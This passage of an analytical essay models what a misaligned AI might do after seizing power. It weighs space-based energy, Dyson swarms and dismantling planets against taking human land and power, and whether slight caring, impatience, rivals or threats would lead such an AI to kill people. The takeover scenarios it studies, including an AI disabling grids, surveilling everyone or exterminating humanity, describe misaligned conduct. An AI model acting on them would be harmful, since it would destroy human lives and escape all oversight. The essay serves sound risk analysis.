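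| Launch cost per kilogram | Cost of one continuous kilowatt in orbit |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | $27,500 |
| $250 | $5,600 |
| $100 | $3,000 |
| $50 | $2,100 |

On the ground, a continuous kilowatt from solar panels with batteries and a backup gas turbine costs about $5,600, the same as in orbit if launches cost $250 a kilogram. Work that can stop at night doesn't need the batteries or turbine. The panels alone cost about $3,000, so for that work orbit has no advantage until launches cost less than $100 a kilogram.

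Launches may well become that cheap. Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 (Foust, 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*). Seven weeks later, SpaceX caught the upper stage at the launch tower after 22.5 hours in orbit (Boyle, 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*). Forethought estimates that a launch would cost $93 a kilogram if both stages flew ten times each, and that fuel and ground operations set a floor of about $13 a kilogram.

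Data centres are the most favourable case for space because they need a lot of power and their product weighs nothing, but estimates disagree about when they would be profitable. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that a data centre in orbit would need 34 to 59 kilograms of equipment for each kilowatt of computing. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) estimates that building and launching this equipment could cost at most $250 to $1,000 a kilogram if the data centre is to compete with one on the ground. Launch alone on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket costs 3.4 to 13.5 times as much. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, describes a later paper in which Turyshev finds that orbit would still be 19 to 29 percent more expensive at $100 a kilogram, unless electricity on the ground cost about 25 cents a kilowatt-hour.

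Forethought expects data centres in orbit and on the ground to cost about the same if launches cost $100 a kilogram. It estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $35 billion over five years in orbit and $37.6 billion on the ground, but chips account for $25.6 billion of each total. Without chips, the orbital data centre costs $9.4 billion and the one on the ground $12 billion. If launches cost $250 a kilogram and the equipment is heavier, the orbital cost without chips rises to $22.6 billion. Launch costs would therefore matter much more to an AI that could make chips cheaply than they do to today's companies.

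Companies are going ahead with orbital data centres anyway. In November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission gave SpaceX permission for a million data-centre satellites. SpaceX must deploy half of them by November 2038, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). Google also plans to put AI chips in orbit.

Space is attractive partly because it has no neighbours to object or compete for grid power. In many parts of the United States, a new data centre can wait five years for a grid connection, and by one estimate that Forethought cites, local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects by mid-2025. Like the owner of the zinc warehouse, people on Earth raise the cost of access while they can still refuse, and some of the money now going into orbit is going there for that reason. After a takeover, an AI could ignore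 the opposition and disconnect other users from the grid, so today's plans are poor evidence that it would prefer space.

An AI trying to grow quickly has another reason to start on the ground. A Starship burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant, roughly a fifth of it methane, to lift 150 tonnes. Burning that methane releases about 330 million joules for each kilogram of cargo, ten times the energy the cargo gains by reaching orbit. Starlink-type panels would take more than two months to generate as much energy as their own launch used, while Binder's plastic panels on the ground would take ten days to generate the energy used to make them. Lighter panels would shorten the two months, but the AI would probably cover a large area of desert before it launched many panels.

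### Factories that use material already in space

Enough Starlink-type panels to match the world's present energy use would weigh about 350 million tonnes. Launching them from Earth would take 2.3 million Starship flights and about four-fifths of the natural gas the world produces in a year. After six doublings, an AI would have to launch 64 times as much to match its industry on the ground.

It could instead launch a small "seed" factory that made more factories out of local rock. Material in space is much easier to move around than material on Earth, because smaller bodies have weaker gravity:

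| Starting point | Energy to lift one kilogram free of its gravity | Sunlight compared with Earth's orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 63 million joules | The same |
| Mars | 13 million joules | 0.4 times |
| Mercury | 9 million joules | 7 times |
| The Moon | 3 million joules | The same |
| An asteroid 10 km across | Under 20 joules | About a seventh |

Even escaping Earth's gravity takes only 63 million joules per kilogram, which is about 17 kilowatt-hours, or 50 cents' worth of electricity at $30 a megawatt-hour. Nearly all the expense of leaving Earth comes from the rockets. A seed factory avoids most of that expense because only the first machines have to be launched from Earth.

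*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) describes a self-replicating factory with a power station, plants that turn ore into metal and plastic, workshops that turn those into machines, and a transport system that makes its own fuel. After about 50 doublings, it would have 10¹⁹ tonnes of structures and machinery and produce 3 × 10²⁴ watts. Halving those totals about 50 times gives a seed factory that weighs about 9,000 tonnes and produces about 3 gigawatts.

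A seed that small would start far behind industry on Earth. If an AI launched it on the first day and both doubled every 1.2 years, the space factory would take about 13 doublings, or 16 years, to reach the world's present energy use. By then, industry on Earth would be using about as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

The factory in space would have to double every five months to catch up by the seventh doubling on Earth. Waste heat at that point would eventually warm the planet by about 4 °C. A seed a thousand times heavier would still have to double every ten months, and would take 60,000 Starship loads just to reach orbit.

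Nobody knows whether a factory in space could grow that fast. It would have no weather or night, but it would probably need chips from Earth for years, and a broken machine might be a long way from spare parts. A detailed 1980 design for a self-copying space probe would have taken 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel so slowly. An AI could surely improve on that, but the improvement might not be enough to reach five months.

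### A swarm of collectors around the Sun

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star to capture the light. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) explains that a solid shell would be practically impossible to build, so most designs use a swarm of separate collectors, each in its own orbit. The paper proposes using simple mirrors and keeping the complicated equipment on or near planets, where it is easier to upgrade. It estimates that construction would take about fifty years.

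The best-known scheme uses the planet Mercury as raw material. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe it as one step towards sending probes to every galaxy within reach, which they calculate would take at most six hours of the Sun's output if each probe carried a 30-gram payload. Their preprint of March 2013 gives the details, while the version in the journal Acta Astronautica shortens them to a paragraph. The scheme works as a loop:

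1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A tenth of the power drives launchers that throw material into space. The rest goes into processing the material or is lost.
3. Factories turn half of the material into collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun, five years after the digging.
4. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, and the machines use it to launch more material.

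The first panels supply about 3 gigawatts, and a tenth of that can lift 34 kilograms of material a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material, made into collectors that weigh 3.9 kilograms a square metre, covers nearly 700 square kilometres. Each five-year round of the loop therefore multiplies the collecting area by almost 700, and six rounds are enough to surround the Sun. With a fuller model, Armstrong and Sandberg find that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of it would disappear in the last four years.

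This means doubling the power supply every seven months for three decades. The calculation accounts for energy and material, but it doesn't show that the launchers, robots and factories could multiply as fast as the collectors. If that equipment doubled every 1.2 years, the project would take about 66 years.

Heat would limit how fast machines could take Mercury apart. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman notes that the machines would beam a large part of the Sun's power onto one small planet. The Sun's entire output would heat the surface to about 97,000 kelvins, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000. If half the energy lifts material and the other half heats the ground, the work can go only as fast as Mercury sheds that heat. It would take about 800 years with the surface kept below 2,000 kelvins, and about 50 years at 4,000.

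The objection is a good one, but the AI would not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg expect most of each collector to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. If collectors weighed a hundredth as much as in the main calculation, 1 percent of Mercury would supply enough material, and removing it would take about 1.7 percent of the energy needed to take apart the whole planet. At 2,000 kelvins, the machines could remove it in about 14 years. They could also take apart asteroids, which are spread out and cool easily. The asteroid belt has only about 1/2,500 of the Earth's mass, but that would be enough for a swarm of very thin collectors. So Mercury would probably last much longer than 31 years, but a swarm might still be possible on about that timescale.

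### From today's energy use to the whole Sun

People now use 2 × 10¹³ watts. This power use would have to double about 13 times to match the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that the Earth intercepts, and about 44 times to match the 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts that the Sun gives off.

| Energy use | Doublings from today | Years, at 1.2 years each |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to bring total warming to 4 °C, if used on Earth | 6.4 | 8 |
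| Enough to bring total warming to 12 °C, if used on Earth | 8.4 | 10 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 13 | 16 |
| A tenth of the Sun's output | 41 | 49 |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 53 |

The slow start of an automated economy would delay each date by nearly four years, and the oceans would delay the warming by about three more years. If energy use doubled every month instead, it would match the sunlight reaching Earth in 13 months and the Sun's output in less than four years. At 3 percent growth a year, reaching those levels would take about 300 and 1,000 years.

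There is little to use between Earth's share of the sunlight and the open space around the Sun. Mercury is much smaller than Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it receives almost the same amount of sunlight. Covering all of Mercury with panels would allow only one more doubling, and the other 30 would need collectors in space.

An AI that kept most of its growth on Earth would make the planet too hot for most people about 40 years before it enclosed the Sun. The gap in the swarm that Yudkowsky describes would then come too late to help them. If growth moved to space within the first six or seven doublings, people could avoid that heat, and the loss of sunlight would become the main danger.

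A swarm of solar collectors inside Earth's orbit would not do much harm at first. When it had captured a tenth of the Sun's light, crops would get about a tenth less light, which farmers could probably survive. If the swarm doubled every 1.2 years, the sky would be dark about four years later. The Earth might not freeze, because the collectors would re-emit most of the captured energy as infrared. But plants can't use infrared for photosynthesis, so people would need lamps to grow food.

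But an AI could expand into space while still expanding on Earth. It would keep adding machines here as long as the next one cost less than a similar one in space. Sunlight in space would be its backstop, and the cheaper it was to use, the sooner the AI would stop expanding on Earth.

The argument that a large solar system could help people is most convincing when it compares costs. Suppose solar power costs 2 a unit in the deserts, 4 on farmland and 3 in space. The AI fills the deserts, then moves to space and leaves the farms alone, even though it does not care about farmers. If space costs 5, perhaps because rockets are more expensive, the AI takes the farms before it moves to space.

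The backstop would also have to grow fast enough to meet the AI's new demand. If the AI's factories in space could supply only a tenth of the new power it wanted once the deserts were full, it would look for the other nine-tenths on Earth, however little space power cost.

The protection is also uncertain because, with Binder's plastic panels, even power from farmland could be cheaper than power from space. And cheap resources in space would not protect people whose land or electricity the AI took in the first few years, before it had many factories there.

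### Taking the Earth apart

An AI with a swarm around the Sun might still want more material, perhaps for computers or for probes to other stars, and could consider dismantling the Earth to get it.

For planets of the same density, the energy needed to pull one apart against its own gravity rises with the fifth power of its radius. The Earth is 2.6 times as wide as Mercury, so it needs about 120 times as much energy, or 2.2 × 10³² joules. Allowing for the Earth's dense core raises this to about 2.5 × 10³² joules. The sunlight that falls on the Earth would take 45 million years to supply that much energy, while the Sun emits it in about a week. An AI therefore could not dismantle the Earth until it had captured a large share of the Sun's output.

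Heat would slow the work even then. On the same assumptions as for Mercury, with the surface at 2,000 kelvins, the work would take about 17,000 years. The AI might find a way around this, since it would have plenty of time and energy, but the problem would be much harder than on Mercury.

The Earth also takes the most energy per kilogram to take apart of any rocky planet. It needs about 42 million joules per kilogram on average, nearly eight times as much as Mercury. An AI that started with the material needing the least energy would use asteroids, the Moon, Mercury and Mars before the Earth. However, the Earth contains about half of all the rocky material in the planets and their larger moons, so an AI that kept doubling the amount of material it used would need the Earth just one doubling after it had used up all the others.

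Much smaller projects on the Earth's surface would endanger people. Lifting the top metre of soil and rock from all the world's land into space would take as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in four and a half years. Scraping the same metre aside to make room for factories would take less than a ten-thousandth of that. An AI would therefore have enough energy to clear every field on Earth long before it had any reason to take the planet apart.

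## What leaving humans alone would cost a patient or impatient AI

An AI that left people their fields, power stations and a tolerable climate could still end up with nearly everything in the solar system, though later. What people need would soon be a negligible share of what the AI had, so sparing them would mainly slow the AI down while its industry was still small.

An indifferent AI would not make even a tiny sacrifice to leave humans alone. The size of the sacrifice matters for an AI that is almost indifferent, which would prefer people to survive but would give up very little for it.

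### How long the delay might be

In a 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. He thought an AI could gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more resources by killing people. The delay depends on how fast the AI develops, and he added that people who expect extremely fast development, as Soares and Yudkowsky do, should expect a delay of hours or days.

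Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research give similar figures. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. This would cost well below a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Greenblatt ranks three ways of sparing people, starting with the most expensive:

- preserving the Earth's environment, which would still probably cost less than a billionth of those resources;
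- letting the environment collapse but keeping people alive in shelters;
- scanning people's brains and running them as software (uploading), which might cost about a trillionth.

Many people would regard the third option as death. Greenblatt also counts it as death if the person did not consent and would still object after thinking it over.

Neither writer shows how he arrived at a month, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer for shelters. Suppose that sheltering and feeding everyone takes as much equipment as the whole world economy has today. An AI that did this after its first doubling would have to give up half its industry, and would need 14 months to recover at Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year. After six doublings, it would have to give up only one sixty-fourth and could recover in about ten days. Waste heat would also start to make the outdoors dangerous after roughly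 six doublings. Greenblatt suggested a similar schedule to a reader, in which the AI would expand at full speed until it could build shelters with a small share of its industry, then pause only if people would otherwise die before the shelters were ready.

Preserving the Earth slows the AI's growth because the AI has to move that growth into space sooner. Suppose it moves after six doublings instead of ten, and industry takes 2.4 years to double in space instead of 1.2 on the ground. Those four doublings then take almost five years longer. Greenblatt guessed that the delay would be less than three years and probably less than one. His guess is reasonable if industry grows almost as fast in space as on the ground, or if it doubles every few months in both places, but it looks too low for an economy that grows at Binder's rate.

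### The cost to an AI that values only the final total

Even an AI that cared only about how much of the universe it eventually controlled would lose some distant galaxies by setting out late, because the expansion of the universe is carrying them out of reach.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how quickly this happens. A light signal sent today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year every year, in distances that leave out the expansion of space. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by about

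3 / 16.5 billion = 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. The proportion is nearly the same for all spacecraft travelling at 2 percent of the speed of light or faster, although slower ships can reach far fewer galaxies.

A month's delay therefore loses the AI about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe, which is within Christiano's range and below Greenblatt's limit. At the same rate, a delay of five years would lose it a billionth, and a delay of less than two days would lose it a trillionth.

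| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

If an AI of this kind valued people's survival at a millionth of everything it could ever have, it would accept a delay of up to 5,000 years to keep them alive. Ord was writing about human civilisation and saw little reason to rush. He argued that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of spacecraft or the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion.

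These figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on the model, and that the limits might not apply if it is wrong. Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits, but the Sun uses only about a ten-billionth of its lifetime supply each year, so this doesn't change the figures much.

The calculation also assumes that a star near the Earth is worth no more than a star anywhere else. Christiano mentions that an AI might care about turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Preserving the Earth could then mean giving up most of what that AI wanted.

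### The cost to an impatient AI

Suppose an AI pauses for *d* years and then continues exactly as it would have done. Everything it was going to achieve happens *d* years later. If its discount rate is *r*, its whole future is worth e^(−*rd*) times as much as before, so the pause costs

1 − e^(−*rd*)

of the total, which is close to *rd* when the delay is short. At a rate of 3 percent a year, which is ordinary for human investors, a month's delay costs 0.03/12, or 0.25 percent. That is about 150 million times what the same month costs an AI with no discount rate.

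| Discount rate | Cost of a month's delay | Cost of a year's delay | When a gain counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 5 billion | Never |
| 0.0012% a year | 1 in a million | 1 in 83,000 | After 58,000 years |
| 0.1% | 1 in 12,000 | 0.1% | After 690 years |
| 1% | 0.08% | 1% | After 69 years |
| 3% | 0.25% | 3% | After 23 years |
| 10% | 0.8% | 10% | After 7 years |

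An AI that would give up one part in a million of its future for people's survival would accept a month's delay only if its discount rate was below about 0.0012 percent a year. The limit would be 0.0001 percent if sparing people took a year, and 0.04 percent if it took a day.

These rates are extremely low. An AI could care about events 10,000 years away almost as much as events next week and still be close to the limit for a month's delay. At 3 percent, it would have to value people's survival at one four-hundredth of its whole future to accept a month's delay, which is much more than caring slightly.

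Christiano and Greenblatt both recognise this problem. Christiano lists a high discount rate among the preferences that could lead an AI to kill people, and thinks such preferences are a more likely cause of death than complete indifference. Redwood Research's notes define an impatient AI as one that would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay, and add that several kinds of preference could have this effect without looking much like impatience.

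Greenblatt also suggests that impatient AIs might be less dangerous. If most of what an AI wanted would lose its value before a takeover was complete, the AI would have less reason to attempt one and more reason to accept a deal with humans. Impatience reduces the danger mainly when the discount rate is high. An AI with a rate of 1 percent a year would lose only 5 percent of the value of its future during a five-year takeover, so it would have nearly as much reason to attempt one as a perfectly patient AI. It would then be too impatient to spare people if its motive for doing so were only one part in a million.

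### Why early losses compound

People who expect an AI to bargain sometimes argue that it could leave humans a tiny share of its resources. One reply is that the resources people hold would matter most at the start. People now use nearly all the raw materials the economy produces, so at first a tiny share would not keep them alive. An AI would also want those materials for power stations and for factories that could build more factories, and everything it gave up would slow its later growth.

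Early losses do compound. If an AI leaves people 5 percent of its starting industry, then after ten doublings its industry is smaller than it would have been by 51 times the size of today's economy. But the industry is only a month behind. In general, if the AI gives up a share *s* of its industry at the start and then grows at rate *g*, it reaches every later size

−ln(1 − *s*) / *g*

years late.

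| Share of starting industry left to people | Delay if industry doubles every 14 months | Delay if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 days | 11 hours |
| 5% | 1 month | 2 days |
| 50% | 14 months | 1 month |
| 90% | 4 years | 3 months |

Christiano's figure of a month's delay therefore fits an AI that grows at Binder's rate and leaves people about 5 percent of industry. His figure of hours or days fits an AI that grows much faster. Leaving people everything they consume now, about four-fifths of output, could delay an AI growing at Binder's rate by nearly three years. The delay would probably be shorter, because bakeries and clothing factories are of little use for making robots.

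Supplying people every year would delay the AI surprisingly little. If their supplies took a tenth of what the AI could invest in new industry at the start, and stayed at that amount forever, the delay would settle at about two months. The industry would soon be so large that the supplies would take up a negligible share of what the AI could invest. The delay would keep growing only if the amount people received grew with the industry. If they always received 5 percent of what the AI could invest, the AI would take nearly three years longer to reach the Sun's whole output.

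The early-resources argument is correct about the size of the industry on any given date, but an AI that values only the final total has little reason to care. Once it has filled the solar system, its industry is the same either way. The return on new machines, 59 percent a year in Binder's model, affects which ore the AI digs first, but it doesn't mean that a month's delay reduces the final total by 5 percent.

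### Short horizons, deadlines and risk

A month's delay really does cost about 5 percent if the AI wants its industry to be as large as possible on a date when growth is still rapid. The cost falls if the AI looks further ahead. Suppose it stays in the solar system, reaches the Sun's whole output in about 57 years, and wants to use as much energy as possible before some final date:

| What the AI wants | Cost of a month's delay | Cost of a year's delay |
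|---|---|---|
| The largest industry on a date during rapid growth | 5% | 45% |
| The most energy within 100 years | 0.2% | 2% |
| The most energy within 1,000 years | 0.009% | 0.1% |
| The most energy within a million years | 1 in 12 million | 1 in a million |

The AI would accept a month's delay for a motive weighted at one part in a million only if it looked at least 83,000 years ahead.

Even a short pause can be very harmful to an AI facing a deadline. Suppose an AI expects an attack in a year and needs its industry to grow by 80 percent to withstand it. At Binder's rate it just manages this, but if it pauses for a month, its industry grows by only 72 percent and it may lose everything. A short pause can also be harmful when an AI has rivals, since falling slightly behind them may permanently lose it part of what it could have controlled.

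Even an unspecified danger can outweigh the loss of distant galaxies. Suppose a patient AI faces one chance in 10,000 each year that some disaster will destroy it before it has spread beyond the Earth. An extra month at that stage means an expected loss of one part in 120,000. This is about eight times what the AI would accept if it were willing to give up one part in a million to leave humans alone, and about 500,000 times the loss in reachable galaxies.

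The estimate of one part in 60 billion therefore assumes that the AI is almost perfectly safe during the delay. That could hold for a superintelligence that had already defeated every opponent. It is much less likely soon after a takeover, when the AI would also have the most to gain from people's electricity and fuel. An AI that cared slightly about people might do better to keep them supplied using few resources while it expanded, and postpone more demanding measures until it was secure.

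### How likely slight caring is

Whether an AI would have any such motive is a separate dispute. Christiano argues that an AI's preferences are likely to be messy, and that it could end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it in many ways. He could imagine a 50 percent chance that it would not care at all, but not a 90 percent chance. For comparison, he notes that people spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, or about $100 a year, on many minor concerns, including the treatment of fictional characters.

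In another exchange with Soares, Christiano pointed out that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, spend more than a millionth of their resources on the interests of weaker creatures. Humans did not evolve specifically to be kind to cows. He argued that it would be surprising if AIs were a million times less kind.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests one way AIs could acquire this much concern. Developers train language models on human writing, and most humans would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it was safe and took almost no resources. An AI that learned from humans might feel the same about humanity.

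In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares replies that making a highly capable AI care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, doubts that AIs would pick up preferences from whatever ideas they came across in training. Humans do this, but the page suggests it is a quirk of our species, perhaps related to peer pressure and tribal ancestry. Even if a young AI did pick up some concern for people, it might lose that concern once it began to examine and modify itself.

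Estimates of how likely an AI is to care about people differ widely. Greenblatt later estimated a chance of about 35 percent that an AI's own preferences would lead it to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people. A commenter under the Redwood Research notes estimated a chance of about 1 percent that training would produce suitable preferences.

One species is very little evidence, and people's concern for weaker creatures hasn't stopped them from driving many species to extinction when they wanted the land. Still, Christiano's argument makes it hard to be nearly certain that AIs would have no concern at all, especially since they learn from human writing and humans have some. The argument gives much less support to any particular figure, such as 35 percent.

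### Whether slight caring would save anyone

A tiny fraction of the universe can still be enormous in absolute terms. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that if preserving the Earth meant giving up one galaxy, the AI would lose a hundred billion stars, however many other galaxies it had. The AI might care about people and still care more about what it could do with that galaxy.

By Ord's figures, the reachable universe has about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in total. A year's delay loses about three galaxies, and a month's delay loses between 17 billion and 1.7 trillion stars, or roughly 2 to 200 for every person alive.

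Another commenter, under the Redwood Research post, describes an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. This AI would not wait a month to avoid killing everyone, even though it cares about every person and would lose only a tiny fraction of the stars it could reach. Killing all 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, the value of 8 million stars. At the rate Ord gives, it would lose that many stars by waiting somewhere between 13 seconds and 21 minutes. The commenter, however, suggests that the AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing people, because they are worth far less than the reachable universe but far more than the solar system.

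So the answer depends on how the AI's concern for people changes as it gets richer. Suppose a household gives 1 percent of its income to charity. It gives $500 when it earns $50,000 and $5,000 when it earns $500,000. An AI with preferences like these might set aside a billionth of its resources for people however large the total was, which would be more than enough to cover a month's delay. One formula for such preferences is

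(1 − *s*) ln *x* + *s* ln *y*

where *x* is what the AI spends on other things, *y* is what it spends on people, and *s* is the share that people receive.

An AI could instead value each extra star as much as the last. It would then compare the value of people's survival with the value of the stars it would lose, and its total wealth wouldn't matter. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* says that preferences with fixed shares can describe how humans behave today, but that long-run preferences are very uncertain.

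Greenblatt replied to the first commenter that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of resources, whatever they turn out to be. He agrees that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep people alive, but doubts that all advanced AIs would be like that. He argues that even people who mostly judge actions by their total benefits would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy.

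His reply is sound as a definition, but it makes slight caring a stronger condition than the phrase suggests, because the AI's concern for people must not shrink as its opportunities grow. Human concern often meets this condition, perhaps partly because people find it hard to feel the difference between a million and a billion. We don't know whether an AI would share that trait.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* raises the further problem that even a preference that earned people a millionth or billionth of the universe would interact with the AI's other preferences. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit them to suit its tastes. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that the AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or might decide that nematodes count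 as people and build a paradise for them instead.

These examples are better evidence that people might not have a good future than that they would all die, because in several of them people survive under conditions they would hate. Christiano replied to Soares that someone who tries to help other creatures and finds that they strongly dislike the help would normally try something else. Soares was not persuaded that AIs would help people this way, but he said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive and change them to suit its preferences.

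Greenblatt estimates probabilities from these considerations by judgement, in notes he calls "pretty low-effort". He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, counting both its own preferences and what others might offer it in return. He puts the chance that a small motive would fail at 20 percent, because the AI might be impatient, caught in a race, or prone to mistakes. He points out that human organisations are very bad at carrying out extremely minor goals, even ones that take few resources.

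He also sees perhaps a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of resources, which lowers the chance of failure to about 15 percent. Multiplying 85 percent by 85 percent gives 72 percent. He adds a little for AIs that would not want to expand quickly, which leaves his estimate of a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity after a takeover, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. He later raised the 25 percent to about 35 percent.

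A 20 percent chance of failure seems low for a motive worth only a millionth of the AI's future, since a discount rate of 0.002 percent a year or a slight risk of disaster would outweigh it. That estimate is more plausible for a motive worth a thousandth of the AI's future, which would outweigh a month's delay at any discount rate up to 1.2 percent a year.

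## Threats, rivals and bargains that could change the order

An AI that gave no weight to human life might attack people before it needed their land, or leave them there longer than the effort of preparing the land alone would suggest. Suppose a hectare of desert takes 5 units of effort to prepare for solar panels. A hectare of farmland takes only 3, but overcoming the farmers takes another 4. The farmland then takes 7 units in total, so the AI starts with the desert.

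Now suppose the AI must spend 3 per hectare guarding itself against the farmers for as long as they live. Removing them saves that 3, so the net cost of the farm drops from 7 to 4 and the AI takes it first. If the farmers instead supply the AI with something worth 2 per hectare, the AI loses that income by removing them, and the net cost rises from 7 to 9.

### People as a threat

Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which could endanger the first even if people alone did not. He thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than making everything it built safe against a future rival, or than monitoring clever people who were trying to evade detection.

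Carl Shulman replied in the comments that the AI would have enough resources to maintain several superintelligent police for every human. The police would not use much energy compared with a human body, and they could also run people's homes and local infrastructure. Christiano likewise thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely by using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

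Both replies are about an AI that already has abundant resources. With today's technology, an AI chip and its cooling use about 1.5 kilowatts. One chip to watch each of 8.3 billion people would take 12 trillion watts, about 60 percent of all the energy people now use. After six doublings of the AI's energy supply, the same chips would take 1 percent of it, and after ten doublings less than 0.1 percent. More efficient chips would shorten the period when guarding everyone takes a large share of the AI's energy, but it could be a real burden in the first few years.

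The AI would probably not need to watch everyone, though. Building a superintelligence currently takes enormous data centres full of chips that only a few factories can make. An AI that controlled those factories and data centres would remove most of the danger Soares describes without killing anyone. It would still have to deal with armies and sabotage. Christiano thinks a weak AI might kill many people during a takeover, either to carry out threats meant to make humans back down or because it had no other way to be sure they were harmless.

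Some people expect almost no middle ground between few deaths and extinction. They argue that humans would fight rather than wait for industry to boil the oceans, and that either humans would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them. One forecast along these lines gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people, a 29 percent chance that it leaves at most a tiny remnant, and an 8 percent chance of anything in between. The forecast's analogy is airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

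The comparison is weak because nobody chooses how hard an airliner hits the ground, whereas an AI could choose to stop fighting once people had lost their weapons and computers. It would have little reason to hunt down the survivors if guarding them took few resources. The same forecast makes a better point, that hospitals, power grids and armies limit deaths until they fail, and deaths then rise suddenly. This is a reason to expect very many deaths, but not necessarily extinction. An AI that disabled the power grid to win a war could kill billions and leave hundreds of millions alive.

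### Rivals and shared deposits

Suppose two AIs can both reach a deposit of 10 tonnes of metal. Each tonne is worth 10 if they mine it now, or 15 if they wait for better machines, even after discounting for the delay.

| | B waits | B digs now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 75 each | A gets 0, B gets 100 |
| **A digs now** | A gets 100, B gets 0 | 50 each |

If B waits, A gets 100 by digging and 75 by waiting. If B digs, A gets 50 by digging and nothing by waiting. So A digs either way, and B does the same for the same reasons. Each ends up with 50, when both could have had 75 by waiting. Economists call this the common-pool problem.

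An AI with a rival can't count on the scarcity rent from a deposit it leaves alone, as a sole owner could. Sinn (1984), in *Common Property Resources, Storage Facilities and Ownership Structures*, modelled oil companies with connected fields, where oil that one company leaves underground seeps towards the others. The price then rises faster than Hotelling's rule requires, and with many small companies it rises at roughly the interest rate plus the rate of seepage. At 5 percent interest, with a fifth of any extra oil seeping away each year, the companies act as if the interest rate were 25 percent. They also pay to store oil in tanks, although leaving it in the ground would cost the industry nothing.

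A perfectly patient AI that expected rivals to take a fifth of whatever it left would behave like an impatient one. It might stockpile fuel long before needing it, and people would lose that fuel sooner.

Rivalry could also postpone some uses of land. In the earlier example, the AI built solar fields early, even though they cost 5 more per unit than fuel, to save cheap fuel for later. If fear of rivals raised its effective discount rate from 10 to 30 percent, a saving of 20 in ten years would be worth only 1 today, and the AI would burn the fuel first. The effect might be small, because rivals would also hurry to claim land first.

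American oil companies went through a race like this in the 1920s and 1930s, when the law gave oil to whoever pumped it out. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) cites government estimates that competing companies recovered only 20 to 25 percent of the oil in a field, while controlled pumping could have recovered 85 to 90 percent. On the Hendrick field in Texas, companies drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 a well, when one for every 80 acres would have drained the field quickly.

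Oil companies agreed to limit output most easily where a few of them dominated a field. The six companies on the Yates field agreed within two months. East Texas had 147 companies, and limits held there only while troops occupied the field in 1931 and under federal controls in 1933. Small companies often resisted limits because they gained from oil that drained in from their neighbours' land. Two or three large AIs would probably agree more easily than a hundred of different sizes.

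### What a few days' lead is worth

Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Getting started a couple of days sooner would not give AIs as a group much more in the long run, but it could give one of them a much larger share. How much larger depends on how fast they grow. If two AIs are equal except that one started earlier, the leader's share of their combined industry is:

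| Doubling time | Three days ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 50.1% | 64% |
| 1 month | 52% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 week | 57% | Nearly all |
| 1 day | 89% | Nearly all |

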